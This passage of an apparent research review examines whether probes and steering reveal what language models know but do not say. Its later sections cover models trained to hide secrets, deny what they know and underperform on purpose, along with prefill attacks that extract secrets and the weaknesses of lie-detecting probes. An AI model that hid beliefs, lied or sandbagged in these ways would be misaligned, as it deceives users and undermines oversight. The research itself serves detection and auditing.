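Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, used more informative controls when they swapped activations within a model's written reasoning. Just before Qwen3.5-4B named one candidate answer, B, they replaced its layer-20 activation with the one from just before it had named another candidate, C. The model then named C 70.0% of the time, compared with 8.6% when the activation came from a random position. When the activation came from just before a different mention of B, the model still named B 98.2% of the time. The effect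 therefore depended on which word the inserted activation had originally preceded. Han and colleagues call the swap's success "close to expected", since the activation before a word must contain the information later layers use to write it. The model's final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases.

### A question that gets the answer out

Ding and Zhang's most useful result does not require the model's activations. They kept the contradictory stories and changed how they asked about the cause, A, and the effect, B.

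| Question | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Is A a "real" cause of B? (Yes/No) | 11.3% | 23.7% |
| Did A cause B? (Yes/No) | 26.3% | 68.8% |
| Does the arrow run from A to B or from B to A? | 71.3% | 97.5% |
| The same two directions as labelled options | 98.8% | 100% |

The 7B model scored below 40% when the lettered options were "Yes, A causes B" and "No, A does not cause B", so the letters themselves don't explain the improvement. The correct option came first in both lettered versions, so this low score also shows that the model doesn't always pick the first option, although reversing the order would test this better.

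An evaluator with only chat access can therefore recover the causal direction from the 7B model about as accurately as the probe does. This removes the main reason for thinking that the information is accessible only through activations. But the result doesn't show that the model had worked out the direction when it answered the plain question, because a new question starts a new computation. A probe reads activations from the original run, which is an advantage if its label is sound.

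The labelled choice is also easier, because it presupposes that one event affects the other, and the model only has to pick the direction. In the smoking story, the model could choose correctly from the common knowledge that lung cancer doesn't make people smoke, without using the stipulation.

The low scores on the plain question may partly reflect its wording. The right answer in these comparisons was always Yes, so any bias towards No lowers the score. When a story says that smoking prevents cancer, the ordinary English answer to whether smoking causes it is "No", even though a causal graph would have an arrow from smoking to cancer. This could explain why the 7B model still scored 11.3% on the "real" cause question when told the direction it had correctly chosen. Worked examples of reasoning raised that score to 78.7%, but Ding and Zhang attribute the gain to a general rule in the examples.

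Forced-choice questions are not always better than free-text ones. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how models judge the urgency of medical problems. On one asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely. But across 60 cases from an earlier study, six models were right 84.4% of the time with a forced letter and 78.7% in free text. In the emergencies that free-text answers appeared to underrate, the models had recommended same-day care, which the graders had classified as "within 24 to 48 hours".

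### Near-perfect probes and uncorrected errors

Medical triage also provides the best-known case of accurate probes that did not lead to better answers. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 400 patient cases, 144 of which contained a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. The model flagged 65 of the hazards (45%), while a linear probe separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues call the 53-point difference between these two figures a gap between knowledge and action.

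That figure is an AUC minus a detection rate, and only the detection rate depends on a cut-off. The figure also depends on how the researchers read the model's answers. They searched for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed equivalents such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A refined search raised the model's detection rate to 72.9%, so about 40 of its 79 apparent misses were adequate warnings that were worded differently.

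The probe's AUC is also weak evidence of medical knowledge. It was 0.964 at layer 0, before the model had done much processing, and the probe averaged activations over all tokens, so a classifier based on word counts might do nearly as well. The probe could also have used the source of each case. Physicians wrote half of the cases, including 132 of the 144 hazards, and the rest were real patient messages. A classifier that recognised only the source would have an AUC of 0.83.

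Basu and colleagues then tried to correct the misses. They also tested Steerling-8B, a model that passes its computation through thousands of named medical concepts, which they could turn up or down.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B: suppress hazard concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling-8B: suppress random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
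| Qwen: set 20 hazard-related features to typical levels for detected hazards | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: add a correction direction at layer 22 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: add a correction direction at layer 23 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The Steerling-8B results look like noise, because suppressing hazard concepts should not help a model notice hazards, and random concepts did about as well. The last two rows show the strongest settings tested. At lower strength, both interventions corrected as many cases as they spoiled. Basu and colleagues do not report whether these interventions caused new false alarms on harmless cases, so steering that made the model recommend urgent care for everyone would look like a success in the table.

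None of these interventions directly tested whether the model can use the information that the probe read. Basu and colleagues call the layer-22 intervention activation patching, but it doesn't copy activations from another run. Both correction directions are the average activation for detected hazards minus the average for missed ones. At layer 23, this direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.50 with the one separating hazardous from harmless cases. Because the keyword search decided which hazards counted as missed, the direction may also partly encode differences in wording, such as "your doctor" versus "the patient's healthcare provider".

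The features in the third row came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many separate features. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change. The features may also have been irrelevant to the model's answer, as in *Decodability is Not Causality*, where removing features used only by the probe changed the probe's reading but not the model's behaviour. Or the intervention may have been too weak to change any answer, since intervening on random features had no effect either. Han and colleagues checked for this in their own steering experiment by steering at the point where the model writes its answer. The answer changed in none of 400 cases, so they drew no conclusion from the experiment.

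Steering towards a probe's reading can work when the task is simpler. Ravulapalli and Chadha tested Pythia-1.4B on word-recall questions. When the model's chosen word differed from the word a probe decoded, they added a direction pointing from the model's word to the probe's. At the end of training, this raised accuracy on 400 questions from 32.3% to 75.3%, after counting any answers it turned from right to wrong. A random direction of the same size corrected only 21 of 271 errors. At an early checkpoint, the same procedure slightly lowered accuracy, from 25.5% to 23.8%. Steering can therefore make the decoded information control the answer, but the probe that chose the targets was trained on the right answers. Ravulapalli and Chadha note that this does not show that the unmodified model uses the same direction.

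## Final answers that can be read before the reasoning ends

A reasoning model may write hundreds of words before it answers. If it settles on an answer early but keeps writing as though undecided, its text leaves out an answer it already holds. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning. In *Reasoning Theater*, they predicted many of DeepSeek-R1's answers to easy questions from the opening of its reasoning, well before the text revealed them. Both a probe on the model's activations and an output method that made the model answer early could do this.

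### Three readings of unfinished reasoning

The researchers tested R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B on four-option questions from two benchmarks. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mainly requires recall, while GPQA-Diamond consists of 198 graduate-level problems in biology, chemistry and physics. After a model had finished, they went back to earlier points in its reasoning and tried to predict the letter it eventually chose, right or wrong, in three ways:

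- An attention probe read the activations of all the text up to that point. The researchers trained it on MMLU-Redux responses cut off at random places and applied it to GPQA-Diamond without further training.
- For forced answering, they cut the reasoning off, inserted the beginning of a final answer, and compared the model's probabilities for A, B, C and D. This requires log probabilities and control over the start of the reply, but no activations.
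- A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the question and the unfinished reasoning and named the option R1 or GPT-OSS seemed to be heading for. Its instructions told it not to solve the question and to return "N/A" if the text showed no clear preference.

Linear probes that read one token at a time stayed close to chance on R1, so the probe results depend on pooling many positions. A probe that pools positions may have assembled some of the answers itself.

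### Easy questions and hard ones

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were already accurate when the reasoning began, and the monitor reached similar accuracy later. On GPQA-Diamond, the probe and the forced answers started out much less accurate, and all three methods improved gradually. To summarise these patterns, Boppana and colleagues smoothed each accuracy curve, measured its slope at every 5% of the reasoning, and averaged the difference between the monitor's slope and that of the probe or the forced answers. They call this average the performativity rate.

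Suppose the probe's accuracy rises from 80% to 95% over the reasoning, while the monitor's rises from 30% to 87%. The rate is the difference between the two increases, 0.57 − 0.15 = 0.42, which is close to the figure for R1 on the easier benchmark.

| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
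| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The difference between benchmarks is very large for R1 but only about twofold for GPT-OSS. A low rate also shows only that the two curves rise in parallel, because a constant gap of 40 points would give a rate of zero. At the start of R1's reasoning on GPQA-Diamond, the probe, the forced answer, or both matched the final answer about 60% of the time. At least one of two independent random guesses would match 44% of the time, so some answers were predictable early even on this benchmark.

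Part of the gap on easy questions arises because the monitor was told not to solve them itself. Otherwise, it could often have predicted R1's answer before R1 wrote anything, because both models would usually be right. This restriction makes sense for testing whether R1's text discloses its answer, but the gap does not show that the answer was available only from R1's activations or outputs.

The probe was also more accurate for larger models, apparently because smaller models had more left to work out as they reasoned. Averaged over the whole response, its accuracy on MMLU-Redux was 55% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs, 73% for a 32-billion-parameter one, and 88% for R1.

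Answers became readable much later in some other tasks. In *Why2Speak*, where models decided whether to intervene or abstain, probes had an AUC of 0.64 to 0.68 through the first three quarters of the reasoning, about the same as a text classifier's 0.631. The AUC jumped to 0.976 at the end, where a probe may be reading the conclusion the model has just written. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) stopped models after their first reasoning step and asked for an answer. The models already had the right answer in fewer than 5% of the trials they eventually got right.

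Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (*Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, 2026) made models answer after every sentence of their reasoning. They kept only problems on which reasoning turned a wrong answer into a different, more confident one. Typically, a single sentence produced most of the rise in confidence, and the forced answer hardly changed afterwards. Where this sentence came depended more on the model family than on the benchmark. Gemma 4 26B reached it after 13% to 23% of its reasoning tokens, and GPT-OSS 20B after 43% to 68%.

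They also tested whether the text after the turning point mattered. When they changed 20% of the numbers up to the turning point and discarded everything after it, GPT-OSS 20B kept its answer to competition mathematics problems in 61% of runs. When they instead changed 20% of the numbers after the turning point, it kept its answer in 95%. With half the numbers changed, it kept its answer in 27% and 72% of runs, respectively. The later text therefore mattered less, but changing half its numbers still changed more than a quarter of the answers. The comparison may also understate the later text's importance, because the model could still read the intact earlier reasoning when the later text was corrupted.

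### Does backtracking reflect doubt?

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "let me reconsider". If R1 wrote such phrases just as often when its answer was already fixed, the apparent doubt would be performative. Boppana and colleagues therefore separated out the responses in which the probe's confidence in one option stayed at or above 90% throughout, which were 215 of R1's 522 responses on MMLU-Redux.

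In these confident responses, the monitor flagged backtracking, reconsideration or a sudden realisation in 2.0% of paragraphs, compared with 4.5% in the others. For GPT-OSS the figures were 5.3% and 9.6%. According to the paper's abstract, such moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's reading, but they also occurred in the confident responses, about half as often. The confident responses probably came from easier questions, which might prompt less backtracking for other reasons.

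Two examples show how an average can hide different processes. When asked what the term "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times, while the probe's confidence in one of them stayed above 90%. When asked what a line of Python 3 code would print, R1 first favoured an answer that fits Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer reached 90%. At step 38, R1 identified the difference between the two versions, and both its text and the probe's prediction changed. R1 could therefore still change its answer after the probe had become highly confident.

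On MMLU-Redux, R1 reconsidered about twice as often in the ten paragraphs after the probe's confidence shifted by 20 percentage points as it did otherwise. The pattern did not appear on GPQA-Diamond, and the results varied with the length of the window and the size of shift counted. The probe cannot yet show whether a written change of mind causes an internal change or reflects one.

### What the probe added

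Forced answering showed the same contrast between easy and hard questions as the probe, so the main finding does not depend on activations. At the start of R1's reasoning on MMLU-Redux, the forced answer was right more often than the probe when the two disagreed. Forced answering also did better for both models on GPQA-Diamond, but the probe did better for GPT-OSS on MMLU-Redux.

The probe's advantage was clearest in the smaller models trained on R1's outputs. Their forced answers improved little during reasoning, and in the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models they became less accurate in the second half. Boppana and colleagues suggest that ending the reasoning abruptly puts these models in an unfamiliar situation. A probe avoids this problem because it doesn't change the text. The probe was also trained on labelled responses, which may explain some of the gap.

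Even when a forced answer works well, it measures something slightly different from an uninterrupted decision. Scalena and colleagues point out that the added prompt pushes the model to commit when it might have kept deliberating. They trained probes to recognise the turning point using labels from forced answers, so the probes have the same limitation. The probes' main benefit is speed, since they read activations the model has already computed and need no extra run after every sentence.

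Probes that predict the final answer can be used to stop the reasoning early. Boppana and colleagues report that this reduced token use by up to 80% on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. When they stopped R1 on MMLU-Redux as soon as the probe's confidence reached 95%, and used the probe's answer, they kept 97% of the original accuracy with 68% fewer tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, a threshold of 80% also kept 97% of the accuracy, with 50% fewer tokens. Early stopping requires the probe to predict the answer well, whether or not the model believes that answer.

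Sarfati and colleagues found a similar pattern in models that forecast world events. Forcing a model to answer before any reasoning recovered most of its final forecasts and its confidence in them. Using the spread of these early answers to decide when to skip the reasoning saved 30% to 47% of tokens without reducing accuracy. Probes' estimates of whether a forecast was right were much better calibrated than the model's stated confidence. When the researchers removed a news article from the prompt, changes in the probe's reading had a rank correlation of 0.57 with changes in the forecast, compared with 0.22 for changes in the written reasoning. The probe thus revealed influences that the reasoning left out, although anyone who can rerun the prompt could also find them by comparing the forecasts.

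### A decision, or the next name?

A probe that predicts an answer partway through the reasoning could be detecting the name the model is about to write. If that name happens to be the final answer, the probe will appear to have detected a decision.

Han and colleagues separated these possibilities with a synthetic puzzle called DecisionDepth, in which several candidates appear in equivalent roles and the model must follow rules to find the right one. They prompted Qwen3.5-4B to write out its reasoning, with its built-in thinking mode turned off, and kept only the responses that reached the right answer. In each, they found the first place where the model was about to name a wrong candidate and had not yet named the right one, which gave 353 positions. They trained two probes of the same design on the activations at these positions, one to predict the candidate about to appear and the other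 to predict the final answer.

The two tasks have different chance levels. The final answer could be any of K candidates, so guessing succeeds 1/K of the time. The next name is always a wrong candidate, so a probe that had learned to exclude the right one would succeed 1/(K − 1) of the time. Averaged over the puzzles, these baselines were 0.186 and 0.234. The emission gap compares how far each probe exceeded its own baseline:

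(0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186) = 0.732 − 0.035 = 0.697.

Han and colleagues found that a probe for the next name was nearly perfect, while one for the final answer was barely above chance. The gap between them, calculated from unrounded figures, was 0.696 (95% interval 0.648 to 0.744). In Llama-3.1-8B the gap was 0.575. In Qwen3.5-4B, the final answer became readable just before the model wrote it in its conclusion. Accuracy rose from 18.2% sixteen tokens before the answer to 39.3% four tokens before and 85.7% one token before.

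A control experiment added a vector for the correct candidate to the activations to check whether the final-answer probe could detect an answer at all. At a tenth of full strength, the vector raised the probe's accuracy from 22.1% to 31.7%. The probe could therefore detect an answer stored along that vector's direction, but the model might store its answer in some other form.

Llama's activations may also have contained no answer for the probe to find. Llama scored at chance on these puzzles when it had to answer without reasoning, so it probably had not solved them by the time it named the first wrong candidate. The experiment shows that a probe that seems to detect a model's decision can instead be detecting its next word, but it does not show that this happened with Boppana and colleagues' probe on questions R1 could answer immediately.

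#### The opposite result

A later test by the same researchers supports the earlier findings. They used Qwen3-8B with thinking turned on, general-knowledge questions from MMLU, and an attention probe over all the preceding text, as in *Reasoning Theater*. At every position where the next option letter in the text differed from the final answer, they again tried to predict both letters. At layer 22, the next-letter probe beat its baseline by 0.230 and the final-answer probe beat its baseline by 0.628. The difference is −0.398, the reverse of the DecisionDepth result.

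On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the final-answer probe predicted the model's own answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one only 11.5%, so the probe was not simply solving the questions. It also exceeded its baseline by 0.402 before the model had mentioned any option letter.

The values −0.398 and 0.696 are not directly comparable, because the experiments differ in model, task, prompt, type of probe and positions tested. The final answer also stays the same throughout a response, which suits a probe that pools many tokens, whereas the next letter keeps changing. Even a predictor that knew the best single letter for each question would predict the next letter correctly only 57.7% of the time.

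Han and colleagues tried to find the cause of the reversal by testing both Qwen models on both tasks with the same attention probe. On DecisionDepth, the probes for the next name did not train reliably, so neither model produced usable results. An exploratory test of Qwen3.5-4B on MMLU favoured the final answer at layer 19, by 0.356. The change of model alone is therefore unlikely to explain the reversal, but the effects of the task, the positions and the probe have not been separated.

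### Steering an answer before the reasoning

Whether an early answer controls the final one is a causal question. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) studied what it calls pre-committed answers in five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Each question had two possible answers. One task, for example, was to judge whether a sentence about sport is plausible. A linear probe predicted the model's eventual answer from the last token before the reasoning. The researchers also replaced the reasoning in 50 correct responses per model and task, first with an ellipsis and then with a similar argument for the wrong answer. The table gives the range across the five models.

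| Task | AUC of probe before reasoning | Answers changed by an ellipsis | Answers changed by a wrong argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Judging sports sentences | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The anachronism results suggest that being able to read an answer early is weak evidence that the model will keep it. Probes predicted the models' answers on this task almost perfectly before the reasoning began, yet a wrong argument changed more than half of them in every model. In logical deduction, the probes were much weaker, but the models kept at least 80% of their answers without the reasoning. An output test on this task revealed answers that a probe on one token largely missed, perhaps because the model could still compute them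 while reading the few words after the ellipsis.

Cox and colleagues then steered the models along the probe's direction, away from answers the models had originally got right. This flipped more answers than steering along random perpendicular directions of the same length. In the smaller models, however, the random directions also flipped many answers, up to about half, as would be expected if steering had damaged the models enough to make them guess.

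When steering changed a model's answer, the reasoning sometimes supported the new answer with an invented fact, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, and sometimes stated the facts correctly but drew a conclusion that contradicted them. Cox and colleagues take the invented facts as evidence that the models could still reason, and the mismatched conclusions as evidence that steering could change the answer without acting through the written reasoning. But in a random sample of 200 responses with changed answers, a language model judged 108 to contain both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow, and only 47 to be coherent arguments from false premises. Over half the sample therefore looked more like damaged reasoning than a skilful defence of a fixed answer.

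The steering also continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have pushed the model directly towards the answer token without changing an earlier belief. That would explain the mismatched conclusions equally well. Stopping the steering before the final sentence would separate the two effects, but Cox and colleagues leave this to future work. In GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model, steering had a negligible effect, even on anachronisms, where the probe's AUC still exceeded 0.9.

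Steering did work in two other reasoning models. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, tested whether Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B would call an external tool, such as a function that sets a device's volume. Probes predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.9 before the reasoning began. At the strongest setting, steering reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and whether it pushed toward or away from calling the tool. Steering with a direction from an unrelated task reversed none. When asked to play "Baby Shark" with only the volume function available, Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't, but after steering it produced reasoning in favor of calling the function and set the volume to 100.

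These decisions may be easier to predict than answers to a puzzle, because the prompt lists the available tools and sometimes lists none. The steering also acted throughout the response, which raises the same doubt as in Cox and colleagues' experiment. The result shows that the direction can influence the decision, but not that the decision was made before the reasoning began.

### Right reasoning, wrong reply

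A model's final reply can also differ from the answer its reasoning reached. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, asked models a question and then challenged the answer in eight further messages, for example by asking "Are you sure?" or suggesting a wrong option. In one case, Qwen3-32B had correctly placed tonsillar tissue between two folds of the throat (option C). When asked whether it was sure, it went through the question again and concluded in its reasoning that "The answer is C," but it gave D in its reply.

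The researchers looked at the first time each initially correct answer became wrong. A language model read only the reasoning and recorded which option the reasoning reached. On a set of general-knowledge questions, the reasoning still supported the right answer in 50.7% of 67 cases. With thinking turned off, the figure was 12.8% of 179 cases. GPT-4o checked 100 of the mismatches between reasoning and answer on two multiple-choice datasets. Its judgment matched the recorded conclusion in 86 cases and differed in one, and it found no clear conclusion in the other 13.

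Li and colleagues conclude that separate reasoning creates the gap between reasoning and reply. However, thinking also made the model change its answers less often, on 12.0% rather than 30.1% of the questions it first answered correctly. Multiplying the figures gives mismatches on about 6.1% of these questions with thinking and 3.9% without it. Thinking's main effect was to reduce the remaining changes, in which the text no longer clearly supported the right answer, from 26.2% to 5.9%.

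Qwen3-32B's probabilities for the option letters just after its reasoning help show where the answer was lost. In 80 mismatched cases, the right letter was the most likely one 83.8% of the time and had an average probability of 0.82. The most likely letter is in effect a forced answer at the end of the reasoning, and it usually disagreed with the model's reply. If the model sampled its replies, some of the mismatches would be unlucky draws. But the mismatches were concentrated in rounds where the user had suggested a specific wrong option, which chance alone would not explain.

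The model has withheld an answer it reached from a user who sees only the reply. Someone with access to the reasoning can read that answer without a probe, but using it to correct the reply proved difficult. When Li and colleagues had the model rewrite its reply to match its reasoning, the rewrite spoiled 56% of the general-knowledge answers it was applied to and corrected only 13%. They attribute this to the user's wrong suggestion, which also appeared in the reasoning and often ended up in the rewritten reply.

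## Models trained to deny what they know

In most cases so far, researchers had to infer that a model held information it did not report. They can remove some of the guesswork by choosing the information themselves and training a model to hide it. Researchers call a model with a deliberately added fault a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies used in biology, and use it to test whether a detection method finds the fault they added.

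### Three kinds of secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to keep three kinds of secret. One version of Gemma 2 9B gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. The word appears nowhere in the training data, so the model has to infer it from sample hints. A version of Llama 3.3 70B obeys an extra instruction in the prompt, such as to reply in Polish, but refuses to reveal the instruction. The instruction is written in Base64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits. Other versions of Gemma give advice that suits a woman, or a man, but deny knowing the user's gender.

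The researchers gave a smaller "auditor" model one exchange with the secret-keeper, plus the output of one tool, and had it guess the secret. Some tools read activations. The logit lens, for example, applies the model's output layer to an intermediate activation and lists the highest-scoring tokens. Other tools only prompt the model. In a prefill attack, the researchers write the first words of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue.

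On everyday prompts, the logit lens and sparse autoencoders raised the auditor's success rate in most settings. They gave almost no help on the original models, so the signal came from the secret. When the prompt asked for the secret directly, questioning the model worked better than reading its activations. Prefill attacks, and a variant in which the model writes the user's next message, uncovered the coded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time. The activation tools gave a smaller improvement over seeing the exchange alone. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without retrieving its secret, so the secret may not be present in its activations. Almost every method failed to get the secret word from direct prompts, although prefill attacks did better when they asked for it in another language.

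The training data also affected the results. For an earlier draft, the researchers trained the Gemma models on little besides the secret, which left such strong traces that activation tools looked unrealistically good at finding the word. They then added ten times as much unrelated chat to the training data.

A later paper, *Activation Oracles* (2025), narrowed the gap between activation tools and questioning by training a language model to answer questions about activations. This model beat earlier activation tools on all three secrets, though only by 59% to 52% on the coded instruction, and it matched or exceeded the best questioning method on two of the three.

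### When a false statement is a lie

A model that denies knowing the user's gender isn't necessarily lying. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, defines a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false at the time. Suppose researchers train a model to say that the sky is green. It may still believe that the sky is blue, in which case it is lying. It may have come to believe that the sky is green. Or it may have learned to produce "green" in response to questions about the sky, with no belief involved. The model's answer is the same in all three cases, but a lie detector should flag only the first.

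A detector should not flag a model's false statement if the model has no contrary belief. Poor results on such a model are therefore weak evidence about the detector's quality, and good results may mean that it has learned to recognise something other than a contrary belief.

Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. The creators of several had checked only that the model behaved as intended. The hint-giving model might have learned which hints to give without representing the word it hinted at. The evidence was strongest for the gender models, because Cywiński and colleagues had tested them on questions whose answers depended on the user's gender.

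The base model can also be unreliable about itself. Researchers have built many model organisms on Llama 3.3 70B, which often confesses to faults it doesn't have. Before any extra training, it wrongly answered yes to 4 of 22 questions about hidden objectives and similar matters. On 160 questions about four hidden behaviours, it falsely confessed 31 times, compared with one and four times for two recent Qwen models. Denials from such an unreliable model are poor evidence that it is lying.

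### Checking what the model believes

Cooney and colleagues trained their own model organisms from two reasoning models, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. They wrote instructions for seven hidden behaviours. Two concerned the user's gender, and a third made the model underperform on maths questions in English but not in other languages. The others included inventing citations on AI safety and flattering Anthropic researchers. The base model answered about 2,000 questions per behaviour with these instructions in its prompt, and another model lightly edited the answers. The researchers then removed the instructions and trained the model on the questions and edited answers. One of the 14 resulting models didn't lie consistently enough, which left 13.

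To check that the model held the belief, the researchers discarded any response whose chain of thought did not clearly show it. In a typical example, a model is asked whether the user is male or female. It reasons that it knows she is female and should deny this, then replies that it has no information about her gender.

But the training data included this kind of reasoning, so the model might have learned to write it by reflex too. Cooney and colleagues therefore devised tasks that differ from those in training and require the model to use the belief without being asked about it. One asks for a French translation of "Yesterday I went to the bakery on the corner", followed by a sentence about being pleased with the trip. The model should write the feminine forms "allée" and "contente" if it believes the user is a woman, and the masculine forms "allé" and "content" if it believes the user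 is a man.

The Qwen 3.5 organisms showed the trained gender in 60% of such tasks on average, and the Qwen 3.6 organisms in 78%. A model can often answer well without using the user's gender, so a perfect score isn't expected. Cywiński and colleagues' female version, by contrast, still assumed a male user 23% of the time. The female versions are the stricter test in French, where masculine forms are the usual default. The maths organisms transferred better, reasoning about underperforming on 94% of new maths problems, including one disguised as a hedge-fund interview puzzle.

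In its final replies, a gender organism nearly meets the working definition of an unreported belief, because it has the information and uses it in translations but denies having it. However, the belief is visible to anyone who can read its chain of thought.

This way of building a test is circular, as Cooney and colleagues acknowledge. To prove that a model is lying, researchers must first show that it believes otherwise, which already requires lie detection. They can therefore include only lies that some method already catches. The test would exclude a model that hid its belief from its own reasoning, although auditors most need to detect that kind of model. Researchers could look for the belief in activations or infer it from the training process, but Cooney and colleagues do not consider any of these methods sufficient alone.

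### Four detectors on two kinds of lie

Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors:

- A reasoning judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, read the conversation, including the model's chain of thought, and rated from 0 to 10 how sure it was that the model had lied. Ratings of 8 or more counted as lies.
- The Apollo probe, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a classifier on the residual stream. Its training data pair the same factual statements with instructions to be honest or to deceive. The researchers cut off the last five words of each statement, so the probe has to detect the effect of the instruction and not whether the statement is true. It averages its score over the tokens of a reply.
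- The Did-You-Lie probe was new. After the reply, the researchers asked "Did you lie in the last message?" and the probe read the activation at the model's "yes" or "no". In some training examples the model lied and then confessed, and in others it lied and denied it. A "no" could therefore come from an honest model or a lying one.
- The unrelated-questions classifier used no activations. It asked 50 yes/no questions that had nothing to do with the possible lie and looked for a pattern in the differences between the log probabilities of "yes" and "no".

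They first tested the detectors on prompted lies. They gave models trivia questions that the models could answer correctly under a neutral prompt, and added one of 64 prompts encouraging honesty or one of 64 encouraging lies. Across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four detectors tended to work better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71. The three detectors that do not read the model's reasoning did much worse on the trained model organisms. The table gives medians.

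| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUC, prompted lies | AUC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Did-You-Lie and Apollo probes both had an AUC of 0.75 on trained lies, so they ranked lies above honest answers about equally well. But the Did-You-Lie probe's balanced accuracy stayed somewhat above chance, while the Apollo probe's fell almost to chance. If the scores for lies and honest answers followed two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.75 would allow a balanced accuracy of at most about 0.68. The Did-You-Lie probe came close to this, while the Apollo probe seems to have had a badly placed cut-off, much like Qwen3-0.6B on the logic questions. Even with an ideal cut-off, both probes would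 have done far worse on trained lies than on prompted ones.

To test whether training caused the decline, Cooney and colleagues put the gender instructions back into the prompt of an ordinary Qwen 3.5 27B. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still scored only 0.50 and 0.51, so they fail on this type of lie even without fine-tuning. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests that its decline came from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may have made the lie harder to detect. It may also have made some denials automatic, in which case not flagging them would be correct.

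#### The judge's advantage

The reasoning judge scored 0.82 on the trained organisms, partly because the researchers had kept only responses whose reasoning revealed the belief, and the judge reads that reasoning. Even so, it scored lower than on prompted lies by the two base models (0.97 and 0.95).

The judge did poorly on models that don't write out their reasoning. On prompted lies by Llama 3.3 70B and three older Gemma models, it scored between 0.52 and 0.60, while the Apollo probe scored between 0.74 and 0.84. The probe detected information that the judge could not get from the text. But the method of asking unrelated questions scored between 0.77 and 0.84 on the same four models using only output probabilities. When Cooney and colleagues replaced those probabilities with activations at the same answers, the median score across models fell from 0.81 to 0.76. Activations therefore had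 little or no advantage over output probabilities on these lies.

### Setting a cut-off for false alarms

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the Apollo probe caught at least 96% of lies with a false-alarm rate of 1%. To get that rate, researchers score many ordinary replies and set the cut-off at the score that only 1% of them exceed. They need to score these replies in the same way as those in the test. The Apollo probe gives each reply a single score, the average of its scores on the reply's tokens.

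Cooney and colleagues found that the released code instead pooled the tokens from all the ordinary replies and set the cut-off at the value that 1% of individual tokens exceeded. They could reproduce the published result only by copying this step. When they calculated one score per reply, the share of lies caught on a role-playing dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%.

Differences in length could produce such an error. Imagine 98 replies of 200 tokens each, with every token scoring below 0.2, and two replies of five tokens each, averaging 0.8 and 0.9. The short replies contribute only 10 of the 19,610 tokens, so the pooled cut-off falls below 0.2 and both count as false alarms, a rate of 2%. For a rate of 1%, the cut-off has to be between 0.8 and 0.9. A lie that scored 0.5 would be caught with the pooled cut-off but missed with the higher one. Whatever the cause in the real data, the correction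 reduced the number of lies caught, which only a higher cut-off could do. The original cut-off was therefore too low, and its true false-alarm rate was almost certainly above 1%.

A correct cut-off can still fail on a different kind of text. All three detectors in the table used cut-offs set on replies to ordinary instructions. If 1% of honest answers in the new test also exceed the cut-off, a detector with a balanced accuracy of 0.52 catches only 5% of lies.

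### Why labelled examples are hard to obtain

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) focuses mainly on strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something. This is narrower than lying and harder to label. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators by instinct, while a poker player bluffs to influence what an opponent thinks. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the opossum. To tell the difference, researchers have to vary what the other party seems to believe and see whether the model adapts.

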